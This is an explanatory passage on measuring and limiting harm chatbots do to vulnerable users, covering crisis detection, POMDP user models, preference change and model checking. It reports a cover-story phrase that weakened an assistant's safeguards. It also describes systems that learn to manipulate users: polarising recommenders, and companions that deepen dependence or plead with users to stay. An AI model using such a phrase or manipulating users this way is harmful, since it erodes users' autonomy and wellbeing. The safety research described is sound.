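Language models respond best to explicit statements. Peart and colleagues cite a test in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts and 51.9% of implicit ones. In another test, simulated users gave signs of risk that take cultural knowledge to recognize, such as plans to visit Aokigahara, a forest in Japan associated with suicide. GPT-4o referred to the risk in 8.3% of its replies and GPT-5 in 41.7%.

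Distress also takes different forms in different groups. In a US survey that Peart and colleagues describe, men reported more anger attacks, substance misuse and risk-taking than women. When researchers counted these symptoms alongside the standard ones, about as many men as women met the criteria for depression (33.3% and 30.6%). In one South Indian community, women often expressed distress through bodily complaints. A detector trained mainly on English sentences about sadness may miss distress in both groups, even if its average sensitivity is 90%. Developers should therefore measure errors separately by language and group, which requires enough labelled cases from each.

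Some users may avoid certain words because they have learned which ones trigger a crisis banner. Direct evidence of how often this happens is scarce, but the Ash audit includes a related case. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not trigger, but the conversational model interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis contacts. If the user had never explained the code, the model would probably have missed it too.

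A cover story can also weaken safeguards. When Stamatis and colleagues followed prompts about suicide and self-harm with the words "This is for a presentation", the share of harmful replies from Ash's conversational model rose from 0.4% to 10%.

Concealment inflates published sensitivity figures. The auditing model found all six cases in the random sample, but those were only the cases clinicians could recognise from the text. Anyone who hid their distress from both the model and the clinicians counts as unaffected. Still, people may conceal less from a chatbot than from a doctor. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants who believed their interviewer was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves. A system that reacts strongly to every alarming word could lose that advantage.

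### What a false alarm costs

Someone who jokes about a terrible week and receives a crisis hotline number may feel watched and write less openly afterwards. If staff review the false alarm, they read a private conversation unnecessarily. Akpinar and colleagues warn that heavy suppression can push users to less restrictive services, and they warn against using their detections to judge individuals.

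False alarms also take up reviewers' time. In the Ash audit, the researchers at first sent clinicians every unhandled conversation that the auditing model had flagged in at least one of four runs. The clinicians could not keep up, so the researchers raised the requirement to three runs. The stricter requirement seems to have missed little, since among 318 conversations flagged only once or twice, the clinicians found none in which a person at risk had gone without crisis contacts.

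The problem is much larger for a general-purpose chatbot. Stanford researchers raise the possibility of crisis responders reviewing flagged chats. If each review took five minutes, the 7.9 million weekly alarms in the example above would require about 16,500 full-time reviewers.

How certain a system should be before it acts depends on the action. If *p* is the probability that the user is in trouble, *B* the benefit of acting when they are, and *C* the cost of acting when they are not, acting is worthwhile when

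*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

At *p* = 12%, the benefit has to be more than 7.4 times the harm. A friendly question about how the user is sleeping could easily meet that condition. Calling the user's family probably would not, since a mistaken call could do serious damage. Each response therefore needs its own threshold, with a higher one for the call than for the question.

Nobody has measured *B* or *C* well, and *B* can be negative even when the alarm is correct. When one participant in Nguyen and colleagues' study told a chatbot about trouble at home, it encouraged her to see a therapist. She replied that she could not afford one and was beginning to hate herself.

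## Modelling the user as a hidden state that the system influences

A detector estimates what condition a user is in now. To choose a reply, a chatbot also needs to predict how that condition will change, including how the reply itself may change it. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) combines the estimate and the prediction in one model. Engineers use POMDPs for problems such as steering a robot with unreliable sensors. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to choosing the best action in a POMDP.

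### The parts of the model

Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, define a POMDP by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, observations and observation probabilities. For a chatbot and its user:

- The hidden states are the conditions the user may be in, here resilient or vulnerable.
- The actions are the chatbot's replies, sorted into a few kinds, here affirming or protective.
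- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and the reply.
- The observations are signals in what the user writes, and the observation probabilities give how often each signal appears in each state.
- The rewards score the outcomes. In a safety check, the chance of harm in each state can take their place.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the reply, so the state must include anything in the user's past that still matters. If people recover more slowly from a second bad period than from a first, the model needs a separate vulnerable state for each.

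The two-state example at the start used one set of transition probabilities for all sessions with the chatbot. Here those probabilities apply to affirming replies, and protective replies have a separate set.

| Between one session and the next | Resilient user becomes vulnerable | Vulnerable user recovers |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0.1% | 5% |
| Affirming replies | 2% | 5% |
| Protective replies | 1% | 10% |

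The differences between these rows represent induced vulnerability. If the three rows were the same, the chatbot could track its users' condition but would not affect it. With protective replies in every session, the vulnerable share would settle at 0.01 / 0.11, or 9.1%, and average harm at about 0.55% of sessions, still slightly above the promised 0.5%.

The first row is the hardest to estimate because chat logs only record what happens when people use a chatbot. A model fitted to them can be used to compare the effects of different replies, but estimating the total vulnerability the chatbot induced also requires data on people who do not use one.

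*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) models the user this way, with five relationship stages as the hidden states. The transitions between stages also depend on a profile of the user, because the same reply may affect a more susceptible person more strongly.

### One update and one prediction

The state estimate is the probability of each hidden state, given the conversation so far. Suppose the estimate that Owen is vulnerable stands at 20% when he writes that nobody else understands him. Suppose also that vulnerable users write something like this in 30% of sessions and resilient users in 5%. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is

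(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.10 = 60%.

If he had written nothing of the kind, the estimate would have fallen to 16%.

The transition probabilities then turn the estimate into a prediction for the next session, which depends on the reply:

- after affirming replies, 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 57.8%
- after protective replies, 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 54.4%.

One session makes little difference. If the chatbot gives the same kind of reply for ten sessions and no further signals arrive, the predictions are 44% and 25%. Both are below 60% because some vulnerable users recover whatever the chatbot does. In practice, new signals arrive, and each prediction is the starting point for the next update.

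Replies can also change the signals. In Sutton and Barto's definition, the probability of an observation depends on the action as well as the state, but Picano and Niyato's model leaves out the action. This matters if the chatbot has just asked Owen whom he talks to. Suppose the question raises the rate of such remarks to 50% among vulnerable users and 25% among resilient ones. His remark then only doubles the odds that he is vulnerable, so the estimate should be 33%, not the 60% that a model ignoring the question would still give.

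### Fast and slow states

Suppose that in any given hour, Owen's acute distress has a 95% chance of continuing and his emotional dependence a 99.95% chance. The distress would then last a full day without a break in 29% of cases and a full week in almost none, while the dependence would last the full week in 92% of cases. A realistic model therefore has to account for the time between messages. Picano and Niyato's model advances one step per turn, so a month between messages has the same effect as a minute.

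The number of states grows quickly as a model includes more conditions. Three levels each of fatigue, distress, dependence, isolation and entrenchment of a false belief give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. If the system can give five kinds of reply, each kind has its own set of transition probabilities, and the number to estimate depends on which conditions can affect one another.

| Assumption | Transition probabilities |
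|---|---|
| Any condition can affect any other | 294,030 |
| Each slow condition depends on its own level and on fatigue | 330 |
| Each condition depends only on its own level | 150 |

The last option is the simplest, but it leaves out how fast-changing conditions, such as fatigue, contribute to slow-changing ones, such as vulnerability. Suppose affirming replies make a resilient user vulnerable with probability 1% when he is rested and 4% when he is tired. If he is tired in a third of his sessions, the average is 2%, and a model without fatigue fits well. If he changes shifts and is tired in two thirds of his sessions, the average rises to 3%, and the long-run chance that he is vulnerable rises from 28.6% to 37.5%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The simpler model would miss this increase.

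Even with few transition probabilities, the state estimate must usually cover all the combinations of state variables, because one signal can have several explanations. If Owen sends a curt message, he may be tired or distressed, so evidence that he slept well makes distress more likely. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller point out that a full estimate becomes intractable in large problems, but that an approximate one can often stay fairly close to it.

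### Emotional phases in a conversation

A hidden Markov model (HMM) has hidden states and signals but no actions, so its transitions do not depend on the system's replies. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (Ragu and Jonelagadda, 2026) uses an HMM to divide conversations into emotional phases. Other models first score how positive and how energetic each utterance is, using the words, the voice and sometimes the face. The HMM then infers which phase most likely produced each score.

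An ordinary HMM tends to switch phases too often. Ragu and Jonelagadda therefore use a "sticky" version, which adds a weight κ to staying in the same phase:

expected chance of staying in phase *k* = (αβ*ₖ* + κ) / (α + κ).

Here β*ₖ* is the phase's overall weight, and α sets how closely the transitions follow these weights. With α = 2 and a phase weight of 25%, the expected chance of staying in the phase is 25% if κ = 0 and 81% if κ = 6. The sticky version also infers how many phases a conversation has, up to a set maximum.

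They tested both versions on transcripts of 57 mock medical consultations. For reference, GPT-5.4 divided the same transcripts into phases.

| | Ordinary HMM | Sticky HMM |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a phase, in utterances | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| Phases only one utterance long | 56% | 6% |
| Agreement with GPT-5.4's phases (0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Match with GPT-5.4's phase boundaries (F1) | 0.27 | 0.30 |

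The longer phases are weak evidence of accuracy, because the added weight is meant to produce them. Agreement with GPT-5.4 is better evidence, although GPT-5.4 was told to mark only changes large enough for a clinician to change approach, which favours long phases. The sticky version was much better at grouping utterances into phases but only slightly better at finding where a phase begins, which a chatbot would need to do to respond promptly to distress.

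Ragu and Jonelagadda also gave GPT-5.4 a summary of the current phase before it wrote the clinician's next reply. Overall, the summary did not significantly improve any of five rated qualities. In the 28 consultations where the current phase had lasted fewer than five turns, the judge preferred the reply written with the summary about 71% of the time. The judge was also GPT-5.4, so human raters would need to confirm the result.

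A model like this could estimate whether Owen is still upset ten minutes after the lawyer's call. It predicts that his current phase will probably continue, but cannot predict whether a different reply would calm him.

### Predicting the effect of a counsellor's reply

*Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents PUMA, a system that models how its replies change the user's hidden state. The users are clients in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people decide to change a habit. In the main tests, the hidden state is the client's stage: not considering a change, considering one, or preparing for it. The next stage depends on the current stage and the counsellor's action, such as asking an open question or reflecting what the client said.

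PUMA's equations give the state estimate that best balances the prediction from the previous turn against the client's latest words. The exact solution matches Bayes' rule, so Owen's numbers would again yield 60%. PUMA favours actions likely to reduce its uncertainty about the client and actions likely to lead to a preferred response.

The actual program replaces much of this arithmetic with language-model prompts. It uses one prompt to get the client's stage and another to maintain written rules about how this client reacts to different actions. These rules could not directly support a guarantee, because a proof needs numerical probabilities or limits on them.

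Luo and colleagues first tested PUMA's estimates on existing transcripts. It identified the current stage in 68.9% of 427 counselling turns, compared with 66.7% for a language model given one long prompt. The difference is about nine turns and could easily be chance. The second test used 133 other transcripts, and the state to be estimated was whether the client was speaking for change, against it, or neither.

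| Method and language model | Current state correct | Next state correct |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompt, Qwen3-8B | 46.3% | 36.4% |
| Long prompt, Qwen3-32B | 60.2% | 43.0% |
| PUMA, Qwen3-8B | 63.9% | 53.2% |

PUMA is substantially better at predicting the next state, and it also outperforms a much larger model. But it is easier to predict what a client will say after the counsellor's actual reply than what the client would have said after a different one. Transcripts cannot be used to test the second kind of prediction, so Luo and colleagues built a simulated client.

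With Qwen3-8B, PUMA brought 75.9% of the simulated clients to the preparation stage, compared with 52.0% for the best alternative. These clients respond according to rules the researchers wrote. A client starts considering change once the counsellor's words have come close enough in meaning to 30% of selected sentences in the client's profile, which cover beliefs, motivations and acceptable plans. In one simulated conversation, about a parent who smokes and a child with asthma, the client's readiness score rose from 0.06 to 1.43 within two turns, after the counsellor brought up second-hand smoke. The test shows that PUMA can find what moves a client of this design, but Luo and colleagues do not treat it as direct evidence of clinical effectiveness.

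### Transition probabilities from simulated users

Other researchers also rely on simulation, because records of how people change over long periods are scarce. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) describes a system that watches a user's face through a webcam and estimates whether they are engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. Its POMDP takes its transition and observation probabilities from 24,929 simulated sessions generated by GPT-4o. In a study with 20 people, Aura's users reported greater learning gains than users of an ordinary Llama-3 chatbot. This result supports the system as a whole but does not show that the probabilities are right.

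Two simulations come closer to modelling the slow states. The user simulator in *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) separates what changes slowly, such as values and the user's position toward the assistant, from how the user acts at each turn. In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), simulated students consult a chatbot, and a language model updates five variables, including self-reliance and dependence on AI, after each exchange. In all ten simulated classrooms, a chatbot told to be affirming left students less self-reliant and more dependent than the control did. Both papers caution that their variables do not measure real people.

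Such simulations are useful for checking that software works and for exploring the consequences of an assumption. But if a language model overestimates how easily people become dependent, a user model fitted to its output will too. Picano and Niyato take some of their figures from studies of real conversations. However, they found no published rate at which users move to a more harmful stage after a neutral reply, so they set it at 6% per turn before adjusting for the user's profile.

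### Differences between people and change within one person

Real data can also mislead if they describe differences between people and the model has to predict change in one person. The psychologist Peter Molenaar has argued that patterns across people match patterns within one person only when a process is ergodic. This requires that everyone follows the same dynamics, and that those dynamics, the averages and the variability stay constant over time. People who learn, recover or become dependent do not meet the second condition.

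Suppose three users each record a quiet week and a busy week of chatbot use, and rate their distress from 0 to 10.

| User | Quiet week | Busy week |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 sessions, distress 3 | 4 sessions, distress 2 |
| B | 6 sessions, distress 6 | 8 sessions, distress 5 |
| C | 10 sessions, distress 9 | 12 sessions, distress 8 |

Across users' averages, each extra weekly session is associated with 0.75 points more distress, but within each user it is associated with 0.5 points less. A model fitted to the averages would predict that two extra sessions raise B's distress by 1.5 points, when it actually falls by 1. The within-person pattern may not be causal either, but it at least describes changes within one person, which is what the model needs to predict.

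Averages can also mislead when everyone changes in the same direction but at different speeds. Suppose half of vulnerable users have a 9% chance of recovering in each session and half have a 1% chance. The average is 5%, and a model that gives everyone this rate predicts that 8% will still not have recovered after 50 sessions. In fact, 31% will not have recovered, nearly all of them from the slower group. A guarantee based on the average rate would therefore overstate long-term recovery.

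Luo and colleagues' simulated client has a similar weakness. It applies the typical gain in readiness from many clients' transcripts to every client, though it sets a separate threshold for each client to reach the preparation stage.

A better model gives each person their own rates and estimates how widely those rates vary. Mehta and colleagues do this in their delusion model, where a chatbot's influence is about three times as strong on a person one standard deviation above average as on a person one standard deviation below. That spread is very uncertain because it was estimated from only 19 people. For a new user, such a model must start with the population's rates and adjust them as evidence arrives, so its predictions are least personal in the first weeks.

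### Several explanations for one chat log

Even a long record of one person may not show how the chatbot's replies affected them, partly because chatbots do not choose replies at random. Suppose affirming and protective replies have the same effect: after either one, a user who is not vulnerable has a 2% chance of becoming vulnerable, and a vulnerable user has a 5% chance of recovering. If the chatbot sends a protective reply whenever a user says that nobody else understands them, 58% of users will be vulnerable in the session after a protective reply, compared with 16% after an affirming one. The protective replies look harmful only because the chatbot sent them to users who were more likely to be vulnerable already.

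A correctly specified POMDP can account for this if its observations include everything that influenced the choice of reply. This is hard to achieve because a language model responds to the whole conversation, while a user model may record only four or five signals. If the chatbot reacts to a bitter tone that the user model doesn't record, the estimated effect of its replies will be wrong. Choosing at random between two acceptable replies would remove this problem.

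Events outside the conversation create another problem. If a call from Owen's lawyer upsets him between two messages, the log shows only that he became upset after the chatbot's reply. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) tries to isolate causes of emotional change in support conversations, but it assumes that a user's earlier emotion and the dialogue history fully determine what the user thinks next, which isn't true when something like the lawyer's call intervenes.

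Concealment is harder to deal with because random assignment does not solve it. Suppose 20% of users are vulnerable, so the remark about not being understood appears in 10% of sessions. After the chatbot starts sending protective replies, the rate falls to 7.5%. Half of the vulnerable users may have recovered, or none may have recovered and half of them may now write exactly as resilient users do, perhaps because the replies made them feel watched. Both explanations predict the same text in every later session, so further logging cannot separate them.

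Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, which means that different values of a model's parameters fit all possible data equally well. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their data, where the labels describe what people wrote and not how convinced or distressed they were. To tell recovery from concealment, a developer needs evidence from outside the chat, such as interviews by someone the user trusts. Without that evidence, a guarantee should hold under both explanations.

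## Deciding which influence is harmful when the user's own judgment has changed

A user model can predict how a person will change, but a prediction doesn't settle whether the change is harmful. Asking the user doesn't settle it either if the influence has changed their judgment. Ruth, another invented user, is a retired bus driver who has outlived most of her friends. In January she would have called an evening with a chatbot a sad way to live. By June she talks to a companion chatbot every night, feels better each time, and sincerely doesn't want to give it up. Months of use helped produce this approval. The companion could have led to it by making her dependent or by simply helping her, so her approval alone doesn't show that the influence was good for her.

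### A model in which the user's judgment can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts this problem in mathematical form. It builds on the Markov decision process, which is like a POMDP except that the system can see the state directly. A Markov decision process normally has one fixed reward function, which scores every action. The paper's dynamic-reward version (DR-MDP) has a separate reward function for each cognitive state the person may be in. A cognitive state, written θ, includes anything that affects how the person judges the system, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ.

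One reply can therefore have two scores, one from January's Ruth and one from June's. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns the highest expected total

Σ *R*_θ(action at each step)

for every θ that the person could reach.

Treating θ as part of the state and using a single reward function that depends on it doesn't help, because someone still has to decide whether to score a reply sent in June by Ruth's judgment in January or in June. Better detection doesn't help either, because the ambiguity remains even when the reward functions and the way θ changes are known, as Carroll and colleagues assume.

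### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original views.

| Who scores the action | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Changed Bob | +100 | −100 |

Bob at first never wants to see this material, even if he comes to believe it, but after he changes he always wants to see it, even if he stops believing it. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

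Suppose the system maximises real-time approval, which means that Bob scores each action as he is at that moment. Original Bob scores the first showing, and changed Bob scores all the later ones. Over *n* steps the totals are

always show: −100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100*n* − 200

never show: 10*n*.

Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, with 20 against 0 for showing the material. Showing the material scores higher over three steps, with 100 against 30, and over ten, with 800 against 100. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple cases with two cognitive states and irreversible influence, influence is optimal over a long enough period if the changed person's average approval can exceed anything the original person would give.

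A defender of real-time approval might answer that original Bob should have given a score far below −100 to an action that would change him so much. But changed Bob could then raise his scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the scores is meaningful only if a point from each Bob is worth the same, which is hard to establish.

Adding up approval over time can even favour influence that the user rejects both before and after it changes her. Another of their examples fits dependence well. Suppose an independent user scores a reply that supports her independence at 5 and one that deepens dependence at 0. Once dependent, she is more enthusiastic about everything and scores the same replies at 25 and 20. She prefers the supportive reply in both states. Always giving that reply earns 50 points over ten sessions. Deepening her dependence for nine sessions and then giving the supportive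 reply earns 0 in the first session, 20 in each of the next eight and 25 in the last, for a total of 185.

Developers may adopt such a standard without meaning to. According to Carroll and colleagues, training a chatbot to maximise the total of a user's ratings for each message in a conversation roughly matches real-time approval. Training it to maximise a single rating given at the end roughly matches approval by the final self.

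Training the chatbot to optimise only its next reply would protect original Bob, because the first showing leaves him 110 points worse off than doing nothing. It would not prevent influence that is rewarded immediately, such as clickbait. A system that appears to optimise one step at a time may also learn a strategy that spans many steps. For example, if it chooses each recommendation to maximise predicted session length and the developer keeps retraining it on the results, it can converge on the best strategy for the whole session.

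### Which version of the user should judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. The four below differ in whose approval counts.

| Whose approval counts | Result for Bob | Result for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| The user at the start | Do nothing | No companion |
| The user at each moment | Show conspiracy theories if there are more than two steps | A companion that deepens dependence if this raises her ratings |
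| The user at the end | Show conspiracy theories, even if there is only one step | A companion that tries to win her final approval |
| Every version of the user | Do nothing | Only a companion that January's Ruth would also prefer to none |

Serving the initial self seems safe in Bob's case only because he starts with views that most people would want to protect. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have kept him one and drawn him back if he changed his mind. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on what a client wants in the first week may keep encouraging unhealthy thinking that the client would otherwise have outgrown. In another example, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and a system that serves his initial self pushes him into that life. He then hates it (−10 points per step), but the system keeps encouraging him.

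Judging actions by the user's final self gives the system even more freedom than real-time approval does. After the change, Bob scores the action that caused it, so a single showing earns 100 points, compared with 10 for doing nothing.

The last row of the table uses a standard that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. A policy passes if

expected total under *R*_θ ≥ expected total under *R*_θ if the system does nothing, for every reachable θ.

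Doing nothing always meets the standard. If other policies meet it too, the standard selects one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making another version worse off. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets it. But when someone is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and a teacher, and every version of them agrees that staying stuck is worst, the standard allows a system to encourage either career.

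For Ruth, the answer depends on what the chatbot does. In January, she might have rejected three hours of chat a night but preferred half an hour to another silent evening, especially if the chatbot also asked about the local choir. A developer who compares only unlimited companionship with none would miss this option.

### What would have happened without the system

Another approach compares how users change with how they would have changed on their own. Carroll and colleagues define the natural evolution of θ as the probability of each sequence of cognitive states when the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. The definition of induced vulnerability makes the same comparison for one kind of change.

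Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, applied this idea to software that chooses what people see online. They could not observe users without a recommender, so they used one that shows random items as a stand-in for having none. They trained a recommender to maximise the sum of three scores, which measured how well its choices suited the user's current preferences, initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed under the random recommender. The second and third scores penalise the system for moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

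| Simulated users' score for the choices, by | Trained on current preferences only | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under the random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalised recommender lost about 30% of the first score, which measures engagement. It scored higher in the other two rows, as expected, because it was trained to do so. A more informative result is that the method still worked when the recommender learned from a model of the users instead of the simulated users themselves. Its total was 15.52, compared with 16.05 for training on the users. However, the same model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total, predicting 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. A developer relying on that estimate would have thought the recommender safer than it was.

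These users were all simulated, and the test was designed so that a recommender would gain by changing their preferences. Real users may change in more complicated ways.

Measuring a chatbot's influence also requires a different baseline, since getting random replies differs from having no chatbot. Studies of social media have compared platforms against chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform, and each comparison measures a different influence. Without her companion, Ruth might have watched television, joined the choir or signed up with a competing chatbot. A developer could estimate the average outcome without the chatbot by asking a random half of new users to wait a few months before starting.

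### Removing the incentive to change the user

The measures described so far track how much a person changes. A developer can also ask whether the system gains anything by changing them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for cases where a recommender manipulates people's opinions as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement.

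In a causal diagram of the system, a recommendation affects the user's hidden opinions, and those opinions affect later clicks. Suppose two students click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because his friends are in the photos. The system's records of them are identical, but only the first is likely to click on an article about national politics next. Users' opinions therefore affect the system's reward even though the system does not record them. In a small simulation, a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users early, which made their later clicks more reliable.

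Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose to remove that reward during training. The developer chooses which causal path counts, such as the path from a reply to the comfort it gives tonight. The training score compares each reply with a baseline reply along that path only, while other variables, such as dependence, keep their natural distributions. This removes an instrumental control incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that a system has such an incentive over a variable if choosing how to influence that variable, separately from everything else, would matter to its score.

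Suppose a companion can answer Ruth in three ways, with these invented scores relative to a neutral reply.

| Reply | Comfort tonight | Later use through dependence | Total | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her not to leave | 4 | +6 | 10 | 4 |
| Listen and sympathise | 6 | +3 | 9 | 6 |
| Listen, then mention the choir | 5 | −1 | 4 | 5 |

A companion trained on the total score asks her not to leave. One trained on the path-specific score listens and sympathises, which is better but also deepens her dependence. The training no longer rewards dependence, but it does not prevent it. The method assumes that such side effects are fairly harmless when the system has no incentive to cause them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that this assumption fails in Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender. A path-specific objective is therefore useful for training a companion,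 but it cannot replace checking what happens to users.

### Three properties a developer could verify

To prove a guarantee, a developer must turn one of these ideas into a property that a program can check against a user model.

The simplest property is that users rarely or never reach a harmful state. For instance, the probability that Ruth becomes severely dependent within a year might have to stay below 1%. Engineers can write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Nobody has to add up approval from different versions of Ruth, but someone has to define the harmful state. If severe dependence means talking every night and missing the companion when it is unavailable, Ruth's comfort itself counts as harm. Her companion may meet the requirement under a definition based on trying to cut back and failing, or dropping friends she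 still has.

The developer could instead require users to stay close to how they would have changed without the system. For an isolated person this can be the wrong goal. Suppose Ruth starts out vulnerable. At the previous section's illustrative rates, the chance that she is vulnerable later is:

| After | No chatbot | Protective replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sessions | 60% | 37% |
| 30 sessions | 22% | 12% |
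| 50 sessions | 9.1% | 9.4% |

A rule that kept the two columns within five points of each other would reject the chatbot after ten sessions because it had helped her. A one-sided rule, that she must be no more likely to be vulnerable than without the chatbot, would allow it for 49 sessions and reject it at the fiftieth, because these replies speed up recovery but also make relapse more likely. The same rule would reject the chatbot after one session for a user who started out resilient. A guarantee of this kind must therefore specify the user's starting state and the time span.

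The last property is that the system influences people only in ways they agreed to beforehand. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, an arrangement economists call a commitment device. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. In January, Ruth could have agreed to nightly conversations on the condition that the companion sometimes mentioned the choir and never asked her to stay. A developer could then check the companion's replies against those terms.

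Prior consent respects Ruth's wishes, but she may have agreed because she was lonely and had no better alternative. She also could not know in January what depending on a companion would be like, just as the would-be poet did not know that he would hate writing poetry. She must therefore be able to change the terms, yet by June the companion may have influenced what she wants. A day's delay before any relaxed limit took effect would protect her from decisions made when tired or upset, but it would do little about dependence, which lasts for months.

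A limit on harmful states is the most practical basis for a guarantee, if the definition of harm counts loss of control and lost relationships rather than affection for the companion. The one-sided comparison with no system can help separate harm the companion caused from harm that would have happened anyway. Consent works best for rules about the companion's behaviour, which a developer can check without knowing how Ruth has changed.

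### The objection from paternalism

Ruth could reasonably object to this. She is a competent adult, the comfort is real, and a company now proposes to discount her opinion because its own product influenced her. Friendship, marriage and therapy also change what people want, and nobody dismisses a happy wife's view of her marriage because the marriage shaped it.

Carroll and colleagues give an example that strengthens her objection. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge when she is tired but is glad of it once she has energy. Her scores are the same as Bob's, but many people who object to what happens to Bob would accept the nudge, or at least hesitate to condemn it. No rule based only on the scores can treat the two cases differently. Anyone who does treat them differently is relying on their own view of which influence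 is legitimate, and in Ruth's case that might be the developer's view of how a retired woman should spend her evenings.

The developer cannot avoid making such a judgment, because training a companion on Ruth's ratings also gives authority to one version of her, whichever is most pleased with the product. The judgment can still take into account what she wants in June. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal by Paul and Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if people afterwards judge themselves better off. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing what people value, so he requires their approval both before and after the nudge. Ruth's approval in June is necessary but not sufficient under his test.

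This reply justifies some measures better than others. Locking Ruth out after an hour would override her choice and might leave her with nobody to talk to. Forbidding the companion to plead with her when she says goodnight restricts only the company's product and leaves her free to talk for as long as she likes. Overruling Ruth herself is much harder to justify and would require evidence, such as repeated failed attempts to cut back, that she is losing something she values.

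## Checking a conversational system against a changing user

A limit on harmful states, such as at most a 1% chance that Ruth becomes severely dependent within a year, is precise enough for a computer program to check. The program needs a user model and a description of how the chatbot chooses its replies. Engineers have long checked network protocols, airbags and pacemakers this way. Picano and Niyato, whose five-stage user model appeared earlier, have applied the method to a chatbot's relationship with its user.

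### Model checking and bounded properties

The method is probabilistic model checking, which Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, describe as automatically building a probabilistic model and analysing it against requirements written in temporal logic. A requirement for a chatbot might be

P≥0.95 [ G≤30 ¬harmful ].

G means "always", ≤30 limits it to the first 30 turns, and ¬ means "not". The property holds if the user has at least a 95% chance of reaching no harmful stage within 30 turns. It is a bounded safety property, which has the general form "no harmful stage within *L* turns, with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ is the tolerance. The tolerance covers the whole period, so a small risk per turn can add up to more than δ. If each turn carried a 0.5% risk of harm, the risk over 30 turns would be 1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 14%, above the 5% tolerance.

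A model checker can calculate the answer by working backwards from the last turn. Let *s*ⱼ(*z*) be the chance that a user now in stage *z* stays safe for *j* more turns. For a safe stage *s*₀ is 1, and

*s*ⱼ(*z*) = Σ P(*z*′ | *z*, reply) × *s*ⱼ₋₁(*z*′), summed over the safe stages *z*′.

Checking 30 turns takes 30 rounds of this arithmetic. At each step, the checker uses the worst reply to verify that users stay safe whatever the chatbot says, or the best reply to design a chatbot that keeps them safe.

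Some systems have too many states to check every one. A language model's reply depends on the whole conversation so far, and nobody could list every possible conversation. Statistical model checking instead runs many simulations and counts how often the requirement fails. If 299 simulated conversations all stay safe, a developer can be 95% confident that the harm rate among such simulated users is below 1%.

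Researchers have also checked models of people. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes a study in which researchers extracted behaviour patterns from clinical data on diabetes patients with insulin pumps, then used model checking to estimate how each pattern affected a patient's blood sugar. The results suggested that switching patterns could improve a patient's blood sugar considerably.

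### A patient following a robot

In robotics, researchers have checked a machine against a person whose condition changes while they use it. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) models a hospital robot that leads a patient along a corridor. The patient's fatigue rises while walking and falls while resting, following exponential equations like those given earlier. At the chosen rates, about 15 minutes of continuous walking exhausts the patient completely. The robot starts, stops and recharges at random times, regardless of how tired the patient is.

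Lestingi and colleagues checked whether the patient would pass out while the robot was moving. The probability was negligible for the first five minutes and above 90% after two hours. The robot's behaviour was the same throughout, so whether it counts as safe depends on the time span in the requirement. They suggest adding a control loop that estimates the patient's fatigue and stops the robot when it is too high, for example when the patient falls behind.

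How quickly the patient tired was an assumption, and better numbers are hard to get. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) reviews formal models of people who work beside robots and finds that probabilistic models need large, reliable datasets that mostly don't exist. For instance, position data from phones and cameras can show a worker crossing a room but not handing a part to a robot.

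### Hidden stages and several possible users

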